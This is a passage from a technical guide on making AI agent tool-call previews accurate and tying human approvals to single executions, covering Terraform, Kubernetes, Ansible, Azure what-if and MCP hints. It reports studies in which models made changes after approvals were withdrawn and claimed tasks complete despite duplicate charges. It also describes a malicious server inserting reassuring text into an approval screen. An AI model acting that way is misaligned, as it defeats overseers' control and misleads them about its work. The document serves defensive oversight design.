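| Brings X's total to four assets | Read from ServiceNow at 14:02 |
| May lower X's clearance and remove other equipment | **Predicted by a model; not checked** |

The preview should use "will" for results the harness has established and "may" for results the model predicts. A model's prediction shouldn't include an exact count, price or file name unless the harness has looked it up. The preview should also show what information the model had, for example "tool description and arguments only; no access to workflows".

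A preview needs the most careful wording when the model predicts no harm. "No other effects" suggests that something has checked for them. "The model predicted no other effects, but nothing has checked this" is longer and less reassuring, but it is accurate. The preview should also store the source of the statement in a separate data field, so that an automated reviewer receives it and a later summary can't present a prediction as a fact.

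## Testing the preview and tying approval to execution

A reviewer usually can't tell from the screen whether a preview is accurate, but the designer can measure how often previews are accurate by comparing them with what the calls do. Even an accurate preview gives no protection if a different call runs or the same call runs twice, so the harness also has to tie each approval to one execution of the previewed call.

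### Comparing previews with recorded effects

Agent-First CLI recommends running the dry run on a known starting state, saving its output, running the real operation and checking that the two match. The test should run automatically every time the code changes. It works for any kind of preview, including a model's prediction. For the `delete_files` tool, it might go like this:

1. Fill a folder with known files, including hidden files, a locked file and a file with no other copy.
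2. Record the state of everything the call could affect, not just the folder.
3. Preview the call and save the preview where nobody can change it later.
4. Run the call with the same arguments and the same account.
5. Wait for other programs to finish reacting, then record the state again.
6. Compare the recorded changes with the saved preview.

The wait matters because some effects come late. When a user deletes an object in Kubernetes, the server may at first only mark it for deletion, and outside programs can then start their cleanup at any time and in any order. A tester who records the state too early will miss that cleanup, so a preview that omits it will wrongly appear accurate.

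The record has to come from the affected system, not from the agent's account of what it did. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, graded agents against a ledger in which simulated services logged every effect. A ledger also shows effects that cancel out. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the final balance looks right, but the ledger records both charges.

A single mismatch between the preview and the real run proves that the preview can be wrong. Because a match shows only that the preview was right for that starting state, the tester should repeat the test from different states. Even a dry run that shares its code with the real run needs this test. If the test runs on a copy that differs from production, it can miss the same errors that a rehearsal on that copy would miss.

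### Precision, recall and severity

Two measures summarise the comparison. *Recall* is the share of real effects that the preview predicted, and *precision* is the share of predicted effects that really happened:

- recall = correctly predicted effects ÷ all real effects
- precision = correctly predicted effects ÷ all predicted effects

Suppose a clean-up of a booking database has 50 real effects, and the preview lists 52 effects, 47 of them real. The preview has three omissions and five false alarms. Its recall is 47 ÷ 50, or 94%, and its precision is 47 ÷ 52, or 90.4%.

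Whether 94% is good depends on the three omissions. If they were all entries in a log, few reviewers would mind. But suppose one was the deletion of the only backup:

| Severity | Real effects | Predicted | Omitted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Reversible with effort | 16 | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| Easily reversed | 30 | 28 | 2 | 93% |
| **All** | **50** | **47** | **3** | **94%** |

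The last row would be the same if all three omissions were trivial, so a test report should break down omissions by severity and describe each irreversible one. A sensible rule is to fail the test for any irreversible omission, whatever the average.

The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as one effect. An email to 40 people could be one effect or 40. If bulk effects are counted one by one, the easy ones dominate the score. In the earlier example with 43 files, a preview that left out only `customers.bak` and `contract.bak` would still have 95% recall. The tester needs a rule for wrong values too. If the preview shows a charge of €90 and the call charges €900, a strict rule would count one omission and one false alarm.

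*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on 17 workflows for coding agents. A program read each project's files and predicted the workflow's effects, and the researchers locked its predictions before running anything. Mean recall per workflow was 0.926 and mean precision was 0.941. The program predicted the full set of effects correctly in 13 of the 17 workflows, compared with 9 for general rules about what each command does.

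For those scores, the program only had to predict which of six broad kinds of effect would occur, such as changing files or using the network. "Changes files" counts as correct whether the command updates a cache or deletes the project, so a preview that has to name the files would probably score lower.

Small tests also provide little evidence about rare omissions. If 60 independent runs produce no irreversible omission, the true rate could still be almost 5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

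### Why a preview comes out wrong

The pattern of mismatches often points to the cause:

| Cause | What the comparison shows | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed state | Objects that someone added, removed or altered after the preview | The mismatch disappears when nothing else can change the state |
| Missing permissions in preview mode | Objects missing from the preview, or a plan to create something that exists | A preview with the right permissions is correct |
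| Randomness | The right number and kind of effects, but different names or choices | Two real runs from the same state also differ |
| Hidden triggers | The same extra effects in run after run | Logs trace them to a script or another program |
| A tool that misreports | A reply that contradicts the recorded state | The tool gives a wrong answer to a question whose answer the tester knows |

**Changed state** is common on live systems. *RIVA* (2026), a paper on infrastructure tools such as Terraform, lists manual hotfixes, automatic scaling and emergency repairs among the changes made outside these tools.

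Missing permissions can make a preview wrong even when it looks complete. HashiCorp explains that some services reply "not found" instead of "forbidden" when an account isn't allowed to read an object. If Terraform's account can create the object but not read it, Terraform treats it as missing and plans to create it again. In rsync, a dry run may list files that the real run lacks permission to write. Agent-First CLI suggests checking write permissions during the dry run.

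Randomness is harmless when it only affects a name. A Terraform plan shows a randomly generated name as "(known after apply)", and the test should check only that a name appears. But if the tool randomly picks which accounts to delete, it should pick them during the preview, save the list and delete those same accounts in the real run.

Zhang and colleagues found hidden triggers in ordinary package installs. When an agent installed the packages for Vite, a tool for building websites, the package manager also ran a script that the project had specified, and the install wrote a file in the workspace. The approval record showed only that a process would run. General rules about package installs predicted the file change, but also network use that didn't occur in that run.

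A tool that returns false results can make both the preview and the test unreliable. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a simulated database that returned an empty result when it didn't recognise a query. It also ignored misspelled filters, so a query meant to select some records returned all of them. A preview built on that database could wrongly show that a deletion affects nobody. The researchers invalidated six pilot runs and discarded 45 more, and they now run 15 checks on the simulator before collecting data.

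Terraform normally raises an error when actual values don't match the planned ones. But for plugins built with an older toolkit, it only logs a warning by default, and most installations don't keep that log, according to HashiCorp's *Data Consistency Errors*. An error also doesn't prove that the plan was wrong. HashiCorp's *Provider produced inconsistent result after apply* attributes one such error to Terraform looking for a new object before the service has made it visible.

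### Refusing an outdated plan

A *stale preview* was correct when the tool computed it, but the state has changed since. Testing can't prevent this, so the harness or the service has to detect the change and reject the call.

With Terraform, the harness first has to make sure that it runs the plan the reviewer saw. A plain `terraform apply` makes a new plan and asks for approval of it, and the `-auto-approve` option skips that prompt. If a reviewer approves the output of `terraform plan` and the harness then runs `terraform apply -auto-approve`, Terraform carries out a second plan that nobody has read. The harness should instead save the reviewed plan to a file and pass that file to `apply`. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform treats passing the file as approval, carries out the operations in it and accepts no further planning options.

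Terraform will not apply a saved plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made. Each snapshot of the record has a *lineage*, which identifies the series it belongs to, and a *serial*, a number that rises with every new snapshot. The plan file stores both values, which must exactly match those of the latest snapshot, according to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*.

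This check covers only Terraform's record. If somebody changes a server by hand in the provider's dashboard, Terraform doesn't save a new snapshot, so it can accept the outdated plan. HashiCorp recommends that anyone using automatic approval make sure nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform. Terraform can also reject a plan because of an unrelated change, since the serial covers the whole record.

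After a refusal, the reviewer will want to know what changed. Terraform can't compare two plans, but *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another forum thread, suggests making a fresh plan and comparing its text with the old one. The harness should save the old text when it shows the plan to the reviewer, because Terraform may not display that plan later. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user found that Terraform wouldn't display the plan once executing it had begun to change the record.

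Kubernetes can check each object separately before updating or deleting it. Its *Preconditions* lists two values that the object must still have: its version and its unique ID. The version changes when anyone alters the object. The ID matters when someone deletes an object and creates another with the same name, since an approval to delete the first shouldn't apply to the second.

Kubernetes can also record which person or program manages each field. With *Server-Side Apply*, a request that would change a field belonging to another manager causes a conflict, because the change might undo someone else's work. According to support.tools, the command-line option `--force-conflicts` takes over the field instead of stopping. The harness should never let the agent add this option on its own.

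Neither check ensures that a group of updates is applied in full or not at all. Kubernetes handles updates to several objects as separate requests, not as one transaction. If an approval covers five objects and the third has changed since the preview, the first two updates will already have happened when the conflict appears. The preview should warn the reviewer that the service may apply only some of the updates.

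### What the approval has to cover

An approval can become invalid even if the object it covers hasn't changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release, after which the owner withdraws the only approval for it. The release files and their destination haven't changed, so a version check passes.

The service must find a single approval that passes every check, because different approvals can satisfy separate checks. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. Someone edits the ticket, creating version 8. The owner grants approval 4 for the new version and then withdraws it, but approval 3 remains live. If the service checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of version 8, it finds approval 3 for the first check and approval 4 for the second. Both checks pass, even though no live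 approval covers version 8.

That approval also has to match the exact request. The harness can store a hash of the tool's name, all the arguments, the account and the environment, and compare it with a hash of the request just before execution. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval component matches decisions to waiting calls by their position in the list, while OpenAI's Agents SDK checks the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories from Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code for flaws that have all since been fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other 5, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have invalidated it, such as a change to the contents of an approved script.

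Any edit therefore needs a new preview. If the reviewer corrects a folder name or the agent adds an option, the result is a new request that the old approval doesn't cover.

The tool itself can change too. *ToolContractGate*, a program by Gupta (2026), checks each request against an approved version of the tool's description. In a synthetic test, it flagged all 35 unsafe requests, while a check of only the arguments' format flagged 8, but Gupta designed the cases around the program's checks. The program verifies the description file only at startup, and it can't detect a change in a service's behavior if the description stays the same.

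An expiry time limits the damage from changes that no check detects. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied language models that approve adjustments in self-adapting systems. Depending on the setting, 3.4% to 24.7% of approvals were right when the model gave them but wrong by the time the system acted. The researchers then gave each approval its own lifetime, shorter when the decision was close to the safety limit or conditions were changing fast. This cut the rate to between 0% and 1.8%. A designer can apply the same idea without their formula. For example, an approval to buy at a fluctuating price could last seconds, and one to archive an old folder perhaps an hour.

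Santos-Grueiro's experiments show why the agent shouldn't make these checks itself. Five models had instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. In 36 runs per model, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions partway through. When the models weren't notified, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task with an unauthorised change in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, those numbers fell to 1 and 0, but two smaller models still completed the task with an unauthorised change in 10 and 15 runs. The service that makes the change has to check the approval in the same step, so that nothing can change between the check and the write.

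All of this assumes that the reviewer saw the real request. In the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, the signers' screens did not show what they were signing. Comparing the executed request with the signed one wouldn't have helped, because the signers had validly signed the request that was executed. The program that draws the approval screen should build it from the stored request that the harness will later send, and the agent should not be able to alter that program.

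### One request from preview to commit

In this invented example, an agent works on an online shop that runs on Kubernetes:

| Time | What happens | Version of the object |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent asks to reduce the shop's web server from 10 copies to 4. The harness reads the live object and does a server-side dry run. | 8467 |
| 10:01 | The reviewer sees "Production shop: 10 copies → 4". The harness stores the request, the preview, the object's ID and version, and an expiry time of 10:16. | 8467 |
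| 10:03 | An engineer raises the number to 16 to cope with a rush of customers. | 8502 |
| 10:04 | The reviewer approves. The harness sends the change on condition that the object is still at version 8467. Kubernetes refuses, and the shop keeps its 16 copies. | 8502 |
| 10:05 | The harness cancels the approval and shows a new preview: "16 copies → 4. The preview you approved showed 10 copies → 4." | 8502 |
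| 10:07 | The reviewer changes the 4 to 12. The harness previews the edited request, "16 copies → 12", and asks again. | 8502 |
| 10:08 | The reviewer approves. The harness marks the approval as used and sends the change for version 8502. Kubernetes accepts it. | 8519 |
| 10:09 | The harness reads the object again, finds 12 copies as predicted, and stores the result with the preview. | 8519 |

Reading the new version number at 10:05 and sending the same change again would have been a mistake, though ordinary programs often handle conflicts this way. It would have cut the shop from 16 copies to 4 during a rush, when the approval was to go from 10 to 4.

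Some conflicts will be harmless, because the version also changes when someone edits a field unrelated to the request. If the new preview is identical to the old one and the requested change is easy to reverse, the designer could let the approval stand and spare the reviewer a second prompt.

### One approval, one execution

Repeating a call that sets the number of copies to 12 does no harm, but repeating a charge can bill the customer twice. Suppose a reviewer approves a charge of €900, the harness sends it, and no reply arrives before the time limit. The agent can't tell whether the service made the charge but the reply was lost, never received the request, or is still working on it.

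Li's study, from September 2026, tested what agents do next by injecting faults into services during 25,930 episodes of work such as billing, sending email and releasing software. It covered nine models. When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

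Checking didn't help when the first request was still on its way. The agent found no charge and sent a second request, and then the first arrived. The strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of these episodes. The rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice, because the agent saw no error and had no reason to check.

Li proves that better reasoning can't solve the first of these problems. Until a delayed request takes effect, the agent can't distinguish it from a lost one, because in both cases it sees no reply and no charge. An agent that always finishes the job must eventually resend a lost request, so it will also resend a delayed one if the delay is long enough. Waiting is safe only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. In a test with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking avoided both duplicates and missed work in only 84% of episodes, and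 the average episode took 50 minutes.

The remedy is an idempotency key, the kind of label that Cordon keeps with each request in its outbox. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result instead of acting again. At first, only some of the study's tools accepted keys. When Li added key support to every tool that needed it, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without being told to.

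The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that kept the original key produced a duplicate. So the harness should create one key for each approval and overwrite any key the agent supplies. Each approval then allows only one execution, however many times the agent retries. In the study's billing service, as in Stripe, a real payment service, repeating a key with different arguments produces an error, which also helps tie the approval to the approved amount.

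For a tool that doesn't accept keys, the harness should at least switch off automatic retries. Silently retrying failed requests lowered the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. After a failed request, the harness should mark the outcome as unknown and ask a person before sending the request again.

These percentages come from simulated services in which Li caused the faults on purpose, so they measure how agents handle a fault, not how often duplicates occur in normal use. They may also make the agents look better than they are, because every task included an instruction to do each action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, duplicates of delayed requests rose from 58% to 71%.

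The user also can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate. In the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate. The harness should compare the service's records with the approvals it has issued, and alert the user when one approval has produced two charges.

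## Signalling that a tool cannot preview

An approval can only be tied to a preview if the tool produced one, and many tools can't. Two common responses from these tools to a preview request are worse than an error message. The tool may return an empty list of changes, which a reviewer will read as "nothing will happen", or it may ignore a dry-run option it doesn't recognise and carry out the call.

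### Empty lists

Ansible, a program for configuring servers, runs a list of tasks, using a different module for each kind. Its dry run is called *check mode*. According to Ansible's *Validating tasks*, modules that support check mode report the changes they would have made, while the others "report nothing and do nothing".

A tool that cannot preview a call is right to do nothing, but if it also reports nothing, the reviewer cannot tell why. Suppose an agent proposes three tasks, and the harness shows the reviewer the two changes that check mode reported. The third task may have had nothing to change, or its module may not support check mode and so may have skipped the check. Check mode also gives no output for a task whose condition depends on the result of an earlier task.

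Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, can also make resources look safe when it hasn't checked them. Its *what-if* operation predicts how a deployment would change the customer's resources. The templates that describe a deployment can contain other templates, and what-if stops expanding them after 500 nested templates, 800 resource groups or five minutes. It then labels the remaining resources "Ignore", the same label it gives to resources that the template doesn't mention and the deployment won't touch.

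### Dry runs that change things

Kubernetes' developers saw the second danger before they built their server-side dry run. In May 2018, Pelisse (2018) warned in *Create dry-run query parameter on CREATE/UPDATE/PATCH/DELETE handlers* that older servers would accept dry-run requests from newer clients and make the changes for real. Pelisse wanted servers to recognise the parameter as early as possible, and suggested that they treat any request containing it as a dry run, even one with `dry-run=false`. Two other developers found that odd, and the final design requires the value `All` instead.

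MCP tools describe their arguments in JSON Schema, which permits extra arguments unless the developer forbids them. If a harness adds `dry_run: true` to a `delete_files` call and the tool has no such argument, the server may ignore the argument and delete the files.

A harness can also cause the problem. Claude::Agent, a Perl library for building agents, has a dry-run mode that blocks the built-in tools for writing files. By default, it still runs custom MCP tools for real because it can't determine whether they write anything. To block a tool that deletes records, a developer has to add its name to a setting. The mode is stricter with shell commands and by default allows only those on an approved list. The documentation warns users not to rely on the mode for security, but someone who turns on a dry run is unlikely to expect it to delete records.

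An Ansible task with `check_mode: false` makes its changes even when the user runs everything with `--check`. As with `make -n`, a harness shouldn't automatically approve a command just because it includes a dry-run option, especially if the agent can edit the task file.

### Five statuses for a preview

To avoid both problems, a preview reply needs a status that is separate from its list of changes. Five statuses cover the cases that a reviewer and a harness have to handle differently. The examples in this table come from an invented tool that changes a customer's address:

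| Status | Meaning | What the reviewer sees | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete preview** | The tool checked every kind of effect the call is known to have, and it lists the changes | "Changes the delivery address on 1 customer and 2 open orders" | Holds the call for review and ties any approval to this preview |
| **Partial preview** | The tool checked some kinds of effect and names the others | The same changes, then "Not checked: emails to the customer" | Looks up what it can about the gaps, and doesn't apply rules meant for complete previews |
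| **No changes found** | The tool checked every known kind of effect and found that the call would change nothing | "No changes: the customer already has this address" | Tells the agent that the call looks unnecessary |
| **Unsupported** | The tool has no means of previewing this call | "No preview available", with the reason | Doesn't repeat the request, and treats the effects as unknown |
| **Preview failed** | The tool can preview this call, but something went wrong this time | "The preview timed out. The effects are unknown." | Tries again if a preview is free of side effects, then treats the effects as unknown |

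The word "complete" describes the tool's search, which can still miss an effect that the tool's developer overlooked. The reply should therefore list the kinds of effect the tool checked, so that a tester can compare it with what the call really does. A language model's prediction should never receive the status "complete preview" or "no changes found", because the model hasn't checked anything.

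A partial preview that lists no changes may have missed some. For example, a Kubernetes dry run of deleting a storage claim doesn't check whether the disk would be deleted too. Knative lists such limitations in its documentation, where a reviewer is unlikely to see them during an approval. The harness can store these limitations and attach them to every preview they apply to.

A single preview can also have gaps. Kubernetes can call outside plugins, known as admission webhooks, to check or change a request. By default, it waits ten seconds for a webhook and rejects the request if it gets no answer, but an administrator can set it to ignore such failures. If a webhook that adds security settings then times out during a dry run, the returned object will lack those settings. The harness would need to be notified of the timeout to label the preview as partial.

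A preview succeeds even when it shows that the call would be rejected. For example, if an agent asks to create a Kubernetes object whose name is already in use, the dry run returns the error `AlreadyExists`, as the real request would. The reviewer should then see "This call would fail: the name is already in use." A harness that treated the error as a failed preview would keep retrying the dry run.

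One call can also mix statuses. For example, what-if might be able to predict only 38 of a deployment's 40 resources. Each resource then needs its own status, and the call as a whole should count as partial. If a reply has no status, the harness should treat the effects as unknown, even if the reply contains "success".

The agent needs the status too. Foreguard, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP tools, intercepts calls that would change something and returns a "dry-run success" so the agent keeps planning. This lets a reviewer see several steps of a plan at once. But if the agent mistakes the reply for a real success, it will base its next steps on a change that never happened. The result should include a plain statement that the call hasn't run.

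Another misleading reply repeats the call in a form that looks like a result. ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* describes a dry-run mode in which each call returns `dryRun: true`, the tool's name and its arguments. This is enough to test approval rules without running any tools, which is the program's purpose. But it doesn't predict what the call would do, so a harness should label it "unsupported" as a preview.

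### How existing tools handle missing support

Four established systems each have a way to deal with calls that they can't preview:

| System | Where developers declare support | What happens without support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | The configuration of each admission webhook | The server rejects the dry run | One undeclared webhook blocks the whole preview |
| Ansible | The module's code and documentation | The module does nothing and reports nothing | A reviewer can take silence for "no changes" |
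| PowerShell | The command's definition | The command doesn't gain the `-WhatIf` option | A command can declare support and still make the change |
| Azure what-if | Microsoft labels each resource in the result | The resource appears as "Unsupported" | Some unchecked resources appear as "Ignore" instead |

Kubernetes has the strictest rule. Its *Dynamic Admission Control* requires each webhook to declare its side effects. `None` means it has none, and `NoneOnDryRun` means it suppresses them during a dry run. If a webhook that applies to the request has declared neither, the server doesn't call it and the dry run fails. The rule is this strict because a webhook might write to an outside database, and the server couldn't undo that.

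In the thread *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, on the forum of the software company Elastic, a user reports that the server rejected a dry run because the webhook `elastic-es-validation-v1.k8s.elastic.co` "does not support dry run". The user found that all nine of Elastic's webhooks had their side effects listed as "Unknown". A reply explained that one way of installing the software sets the correct value, so the webhooks may have been harmless. The strict rule therefore blocked a preview that would probably have been safe. But the error identified the webhook responsible, so the user knew what to fix, and the rejected request changed nothing.

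PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, has a `-WhatIf` option that shows what a command would do. According to Microsoft, the first step in adding it to a function is to declare `SupportsShouldProcess`. The function can then call `ShouldProcess` before each change to find out whether to go ahead. Microsoft's *Cmdlet.ShouldProcess Method* tells developers to declare `SupportsShouldProcess` if and only if the command calls `ShouldProcess`.

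A PowerShell function can declare support for `-WhatIf` and then ignore it. vexx32 (2018), in *Implementing ShouldProcess For Your Functions*, gives the example of a function called `Remove-Thing` that makes the declaration but deletes things without calling `ShouldProcess`. PowerShell would accept `Remove-Thing -WhatIf`, and the function would still delete them. To catch this, a harness can test the function on disposable data, which is more reliable than searching its code for the missing call. PowerShell passes the `-WhatIf` setting on to any command the function uses, so a function that makes all its changes through commands with proper support doesn't need to call `ShouldProcess` itself.

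Ansible's developers declare support for check mode in a module's code with `supports_check_mode=True`, but this wasn't enough for users who wanted to know in advance whether a module supported it. In *How to document support for check mode for a module*, Maier (2021) asked how to include the declaration in a module's documentation, because the documentation generator couldn't read it from the code. Ansible's documentation now has a field for the level of support, with room for an explanation.

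Ansible's `command` module, which runs any command the user gives it, is a good example of a tool that documents the limits of its preview. *command.py* lists the module's support for check mode as "partial" because an arbitrary command can't follow the rules of check mode. As a workaround, the user can name a file that the command creates, and Ansible skips the command if that file already exists. Check mode can then predict whether the command would run, but not what it would do.

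Azure's what-if has the most useful format for a reviewer, despite the trouble with "Ignore". Microsoft's *Deployments* lists "Unsupported" and "NoChange" as separate labels, so a reviewer can distinguish a resource that what-if can't handle from one that won't change. Each result can also include an explanation in the `unsupported_reason` field, which is documented in Microsoft's *WhatIfChange Class*. These labels don't cover the contents of linked templates. Microsoft's *Bicep What-If* warns that the operation doesn't expand them, so a harness should search for such links and report them as unchecked.

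### What MCP's hints tell a client

MCP has no equivalent of these labels among its hints, which describe a tool in general terms. Model Context Protocol maintainers define four, each either true or false:

| Hint | What "true" means | Value if the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
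| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people, services or content | True |

These cautious defaults assume the worst about an unlabelled tool, though the maintainers add that clients vary in how strictly they follow them.

A client can't rely on a hint from an untrusted server, since the server can set `readOnlyHint` to true and still delete the user's files. During the original discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every hint from an untrusted server. The specification calls all these flags hints and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

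Marking a harmless tool as destructive causes an unnecessary prompt, while marking a destructive tool as harmless can cause a loss. Foreguard takes a sensible middle course and always accepts a hint that raises its estimate of the risk. It accepts one that lowers the estimate only if nothing in the tool's name or the call's arguments suggests that the call would change something, so marking `delete_file` as read-only has no effect.

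Foreguard's developer compared its judgements with the hints on ten MCP servers. Of their 98 tools, 63 had a `readOnlyHint`, and Foreguard's judgements, based on the tools' names alone, matched 51 of those hints. In the other 12 cases Foreguard was stricter, so it never classed a tool as read-only when the hint marked it as making changes. The sample is small, and the test treated the hints as correct, so it couldn't reveal a tool that both Foreguard and the server had wrongly classed as read-only.

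Even a true hint doesn't replace a preview. In the maintainers' example, an agent tries to clean up old files, and `destructiveHint` prompts the client to show a dialog listing what the agent is about to delete. The hint can signal that the dialog is needed, but the list has to come from somewhere else.

### A census of 98,291 tools

Trofimov and Novikov measured how developers use the hints. On 27 July 2026 they took a copy of the official MCP registry, which listed 18,688 distinct servers. About half offered no remote address, so the researchers couldn't query them without running the servers' software. They contacted the other 9,234 and got tool lists from 4,838, which contained 98,291 tools in total.

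The hints looked common, but a single publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and had set all four hints on every one:

| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| A meaningful value for `destructiveHint` | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The third row is low because `destructiveHint` is meaningful only for tools that make changes. Developers had set it on 65.8% of tools, but mostly on tools they had also marked read-only. So for roughly seven in eight tools, the only hint about destruction gave a client no information beyond what it already had or assumed.

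The 3% in the last row reflects what developers declare, not what the tools do, because the researchers called none of the tools. Tools without hints may also be able to destroy data. The census also left out servers that run only on the user's own computer. File and shell tools often run there, so the census figures may not apply to the tools behind many of the accidents described earlier.

According to Trofimov and Novikov, to stop an agent from committing too early, a client needs a way to see or control an effect before it happens, such as a dry run, a price quote or a hold that expires. None of the four hints can indicate that a tool offers any of these. A developer can still add a `dry_run` argument or a separate quote tool, but a harness then has to handle each tool's method separately.

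### Whether MCP has a standard preview

Trofimov and Novikov's analysis includes the protocol's November 2025 revision, which added experimental *tasks*. These let a client start a long operation and check later whether it has finished. Tasks help a client find out the result after a call, but they don't provide a preview.

Judging by their titles, the proposals that the MCP maintainers listed in March 2026 don't fill the gap either. One broad proposal covers trust and sensitive data, and another covers annotations for governance and user interfaces. The other three would add hints about unsafe output, secrets and trust. The maintainers also mention related proposals for "preflight checks" but don't describe them.

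The Model Context Protocol's Tool Annotations Interest Group, made up of companies and developers, is now considering the future of the hints. One question in its charter is whether the protocol should have hints that can change from one call to the next. Such a hint could mark a shell tool as read-only when it lists a folder and as destructive when it deletes one. A tool would no longer need a single label for all its calls, but the hint still wouldn't list the files that a call would delete.

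Neither the maintainers' March post nor Trofimov and Novikov's analysis covers the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026. A designer should check that revision for a standard preview before inventing a private one.

Some developers have already tried private preview switches. MCP messages have a field named `_meta` for information that the standard doesn't define, and MCP For Humans uses it for a switch called `_meta.preview`. In its demonstration file server, the `edit_file` tool always produces a comparison of the old and new text. With the switch on, it does this without changing the file. If the user agrees to the change, the client sends the call again without the switch.

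This design keeps the preview close to the real edit and doesn't add a second tool that might confuse the model. Its weakness, which Pelisse described, is that the switch is added to an ordinary call, so a server that doesn't support it could ignore it and edit the file. A client can use the switch safely only with servers already known to support it.

### An illustrated exchange

The example messages below are invented, aren't part of MCP or any product, and omit details such as authentication. An online shop's `issue_refund` tool can preview refunds for the shop's own sales but not for items that partner shops sold through its website.

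First, the server declares what it can preview. The client reads this along with the list of tools, before it sends any calls:

```json
{
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "preview": {
    "method": "preview_call",
    "support": "depends_on_arguments",
    "checks": ["payments", "order_records"],
    "does_not_check": ["emails"],
    "side_effects_of_preview": "none"
  }
}
```

The agent then proposes a refund, and the harness asks for a preview:

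```json
{
  "method": "preview_call",
  "id": "pv-301",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order": "A-1177",
    "amount": "240.00",
    "currency": "EUR"
  }
}
```

A partner shop sold this order, so the server replies that it can't preview the refund:

```json
{
  "id": "pv-301",
  "status": "unsupported",
  "executed": false,
  "reason": {
    "code": "external_system",
    "text": "A partner shop calculates the fees for this order, and its system has no dry run."
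  },
  "retry_may_help": false,
  "alternatives": [
    {
      "tool": "get_refund_terms",
      "effect": "read",
      "provides": "The partner's fees and time limit"
    },
    {
      "tool": "create_refund_draft",
      "effect": "write",
      "provides": "A draft that staff can release or delete"
    }
  ]
}
```

The reply contains no list of changes. If it included an empty list, a program that counts changes might show the reviewer "0 changes" without checking the status.

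The reason appears as both a code and text. The code lets the harness choose a response without interpreting the text, which is for the reviewer. Because the server writes the text, the approval screen should show it as the server's explanation, below a heading that the harness writes. Otherwise a malicious server could put "This refund is safe to approve" at the top of the screen.

The alternatives are suggestions, and the harness should apply its usual rules to each. Looking up the refund terms only reads data, but creating a draft changes something and may need its own approval. The line `"executed": false` is only the server's claim, so for an important call the harness can check the order record to make sure no refund has appeared.

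For a refund on one of the shop's own sales, the same tool would return a partial preview. It would list the payment and the changes to the order, and mark any emails to the customer as unchecked.

### Why the declaration has to come first

When dry-run is an option inside an ordinary call, a client has to know whether the tool supports it before sending the call. Without a declaration, the client can only find out by sending a preview request, and a tool that doesn't support previews may delete the data before the client learns this.

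Requesting a preview through a separate method, like `preview_call` in the illustration, is safer when a client wrongly assumes that a server supports previews. An old server should return an error for a method it doesn't recognize, or for an unknown tool such as `preview_delete_files`. If the client requests the preview with an extra argument instead, the old server still receives a valid request to delete the files.

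A declaration is still useful when preview is a separate method. It lists the kinds of effect the preview covers, and it lets the harness handle tools that have no preview ahead of time rather than finding out while a reviewer is waiting.

The declaration has to describe the program that will do the work, which may not be the one that receives the request. Kubernetes can pass some requests on to additional servers, and in the 2018 discussion Daniel Smith pointed out that the main server would need a way to determine whether each of those supported dry runs. The developers considered checking the published interface description, which lists the parameters each operation accepts. A harness that reaches its tools through a gateway has the same problem, because the gateway may support preview requests but forward an ordinary call to a tool that doesn't.

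Like the hints, a declaration can be false, as `Remove-Thing` shows. The MCP maintainers distinguish hints, which are useful even if some are wrong, from contracts, which are useful only if they are true. A promise that a preview won't change anything is a contract, and the maintainers want other parts of the system to enforce contracts. The preview can run with read-only credentials, if the service permits them, or in a sandbox without network access. If neither is possible, the designer should first test the preview on disposable data to check that nothing changes, then repeat the test whenever the tool's version changes.

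## Acting when no preview is available

When a tool's preview is partial, unsupported or failed, the harness still has to decide what to do with the call. If it runs every such call, the tools that nobody can check are the ones that run unchecked. If it refuses them all, the agent may be unable to send an email or book a flight. Two questions sort out most cases:

1. Can anyone undo the effect?
2. Does it reach other people, money or production systems?

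| | Stays within the user's own work | Reaches other people, money or production |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can undo it** | Save the old state, run the call and log it | Reduce the risk with the options below, then ask unless a standing rule already allows the call |
| **Nobody can undo it, or nobody knows** | Look for a reversible way to do it, and ask if there is none | Go through all the options, ask with the gap stated, and refuse if nobody answers |

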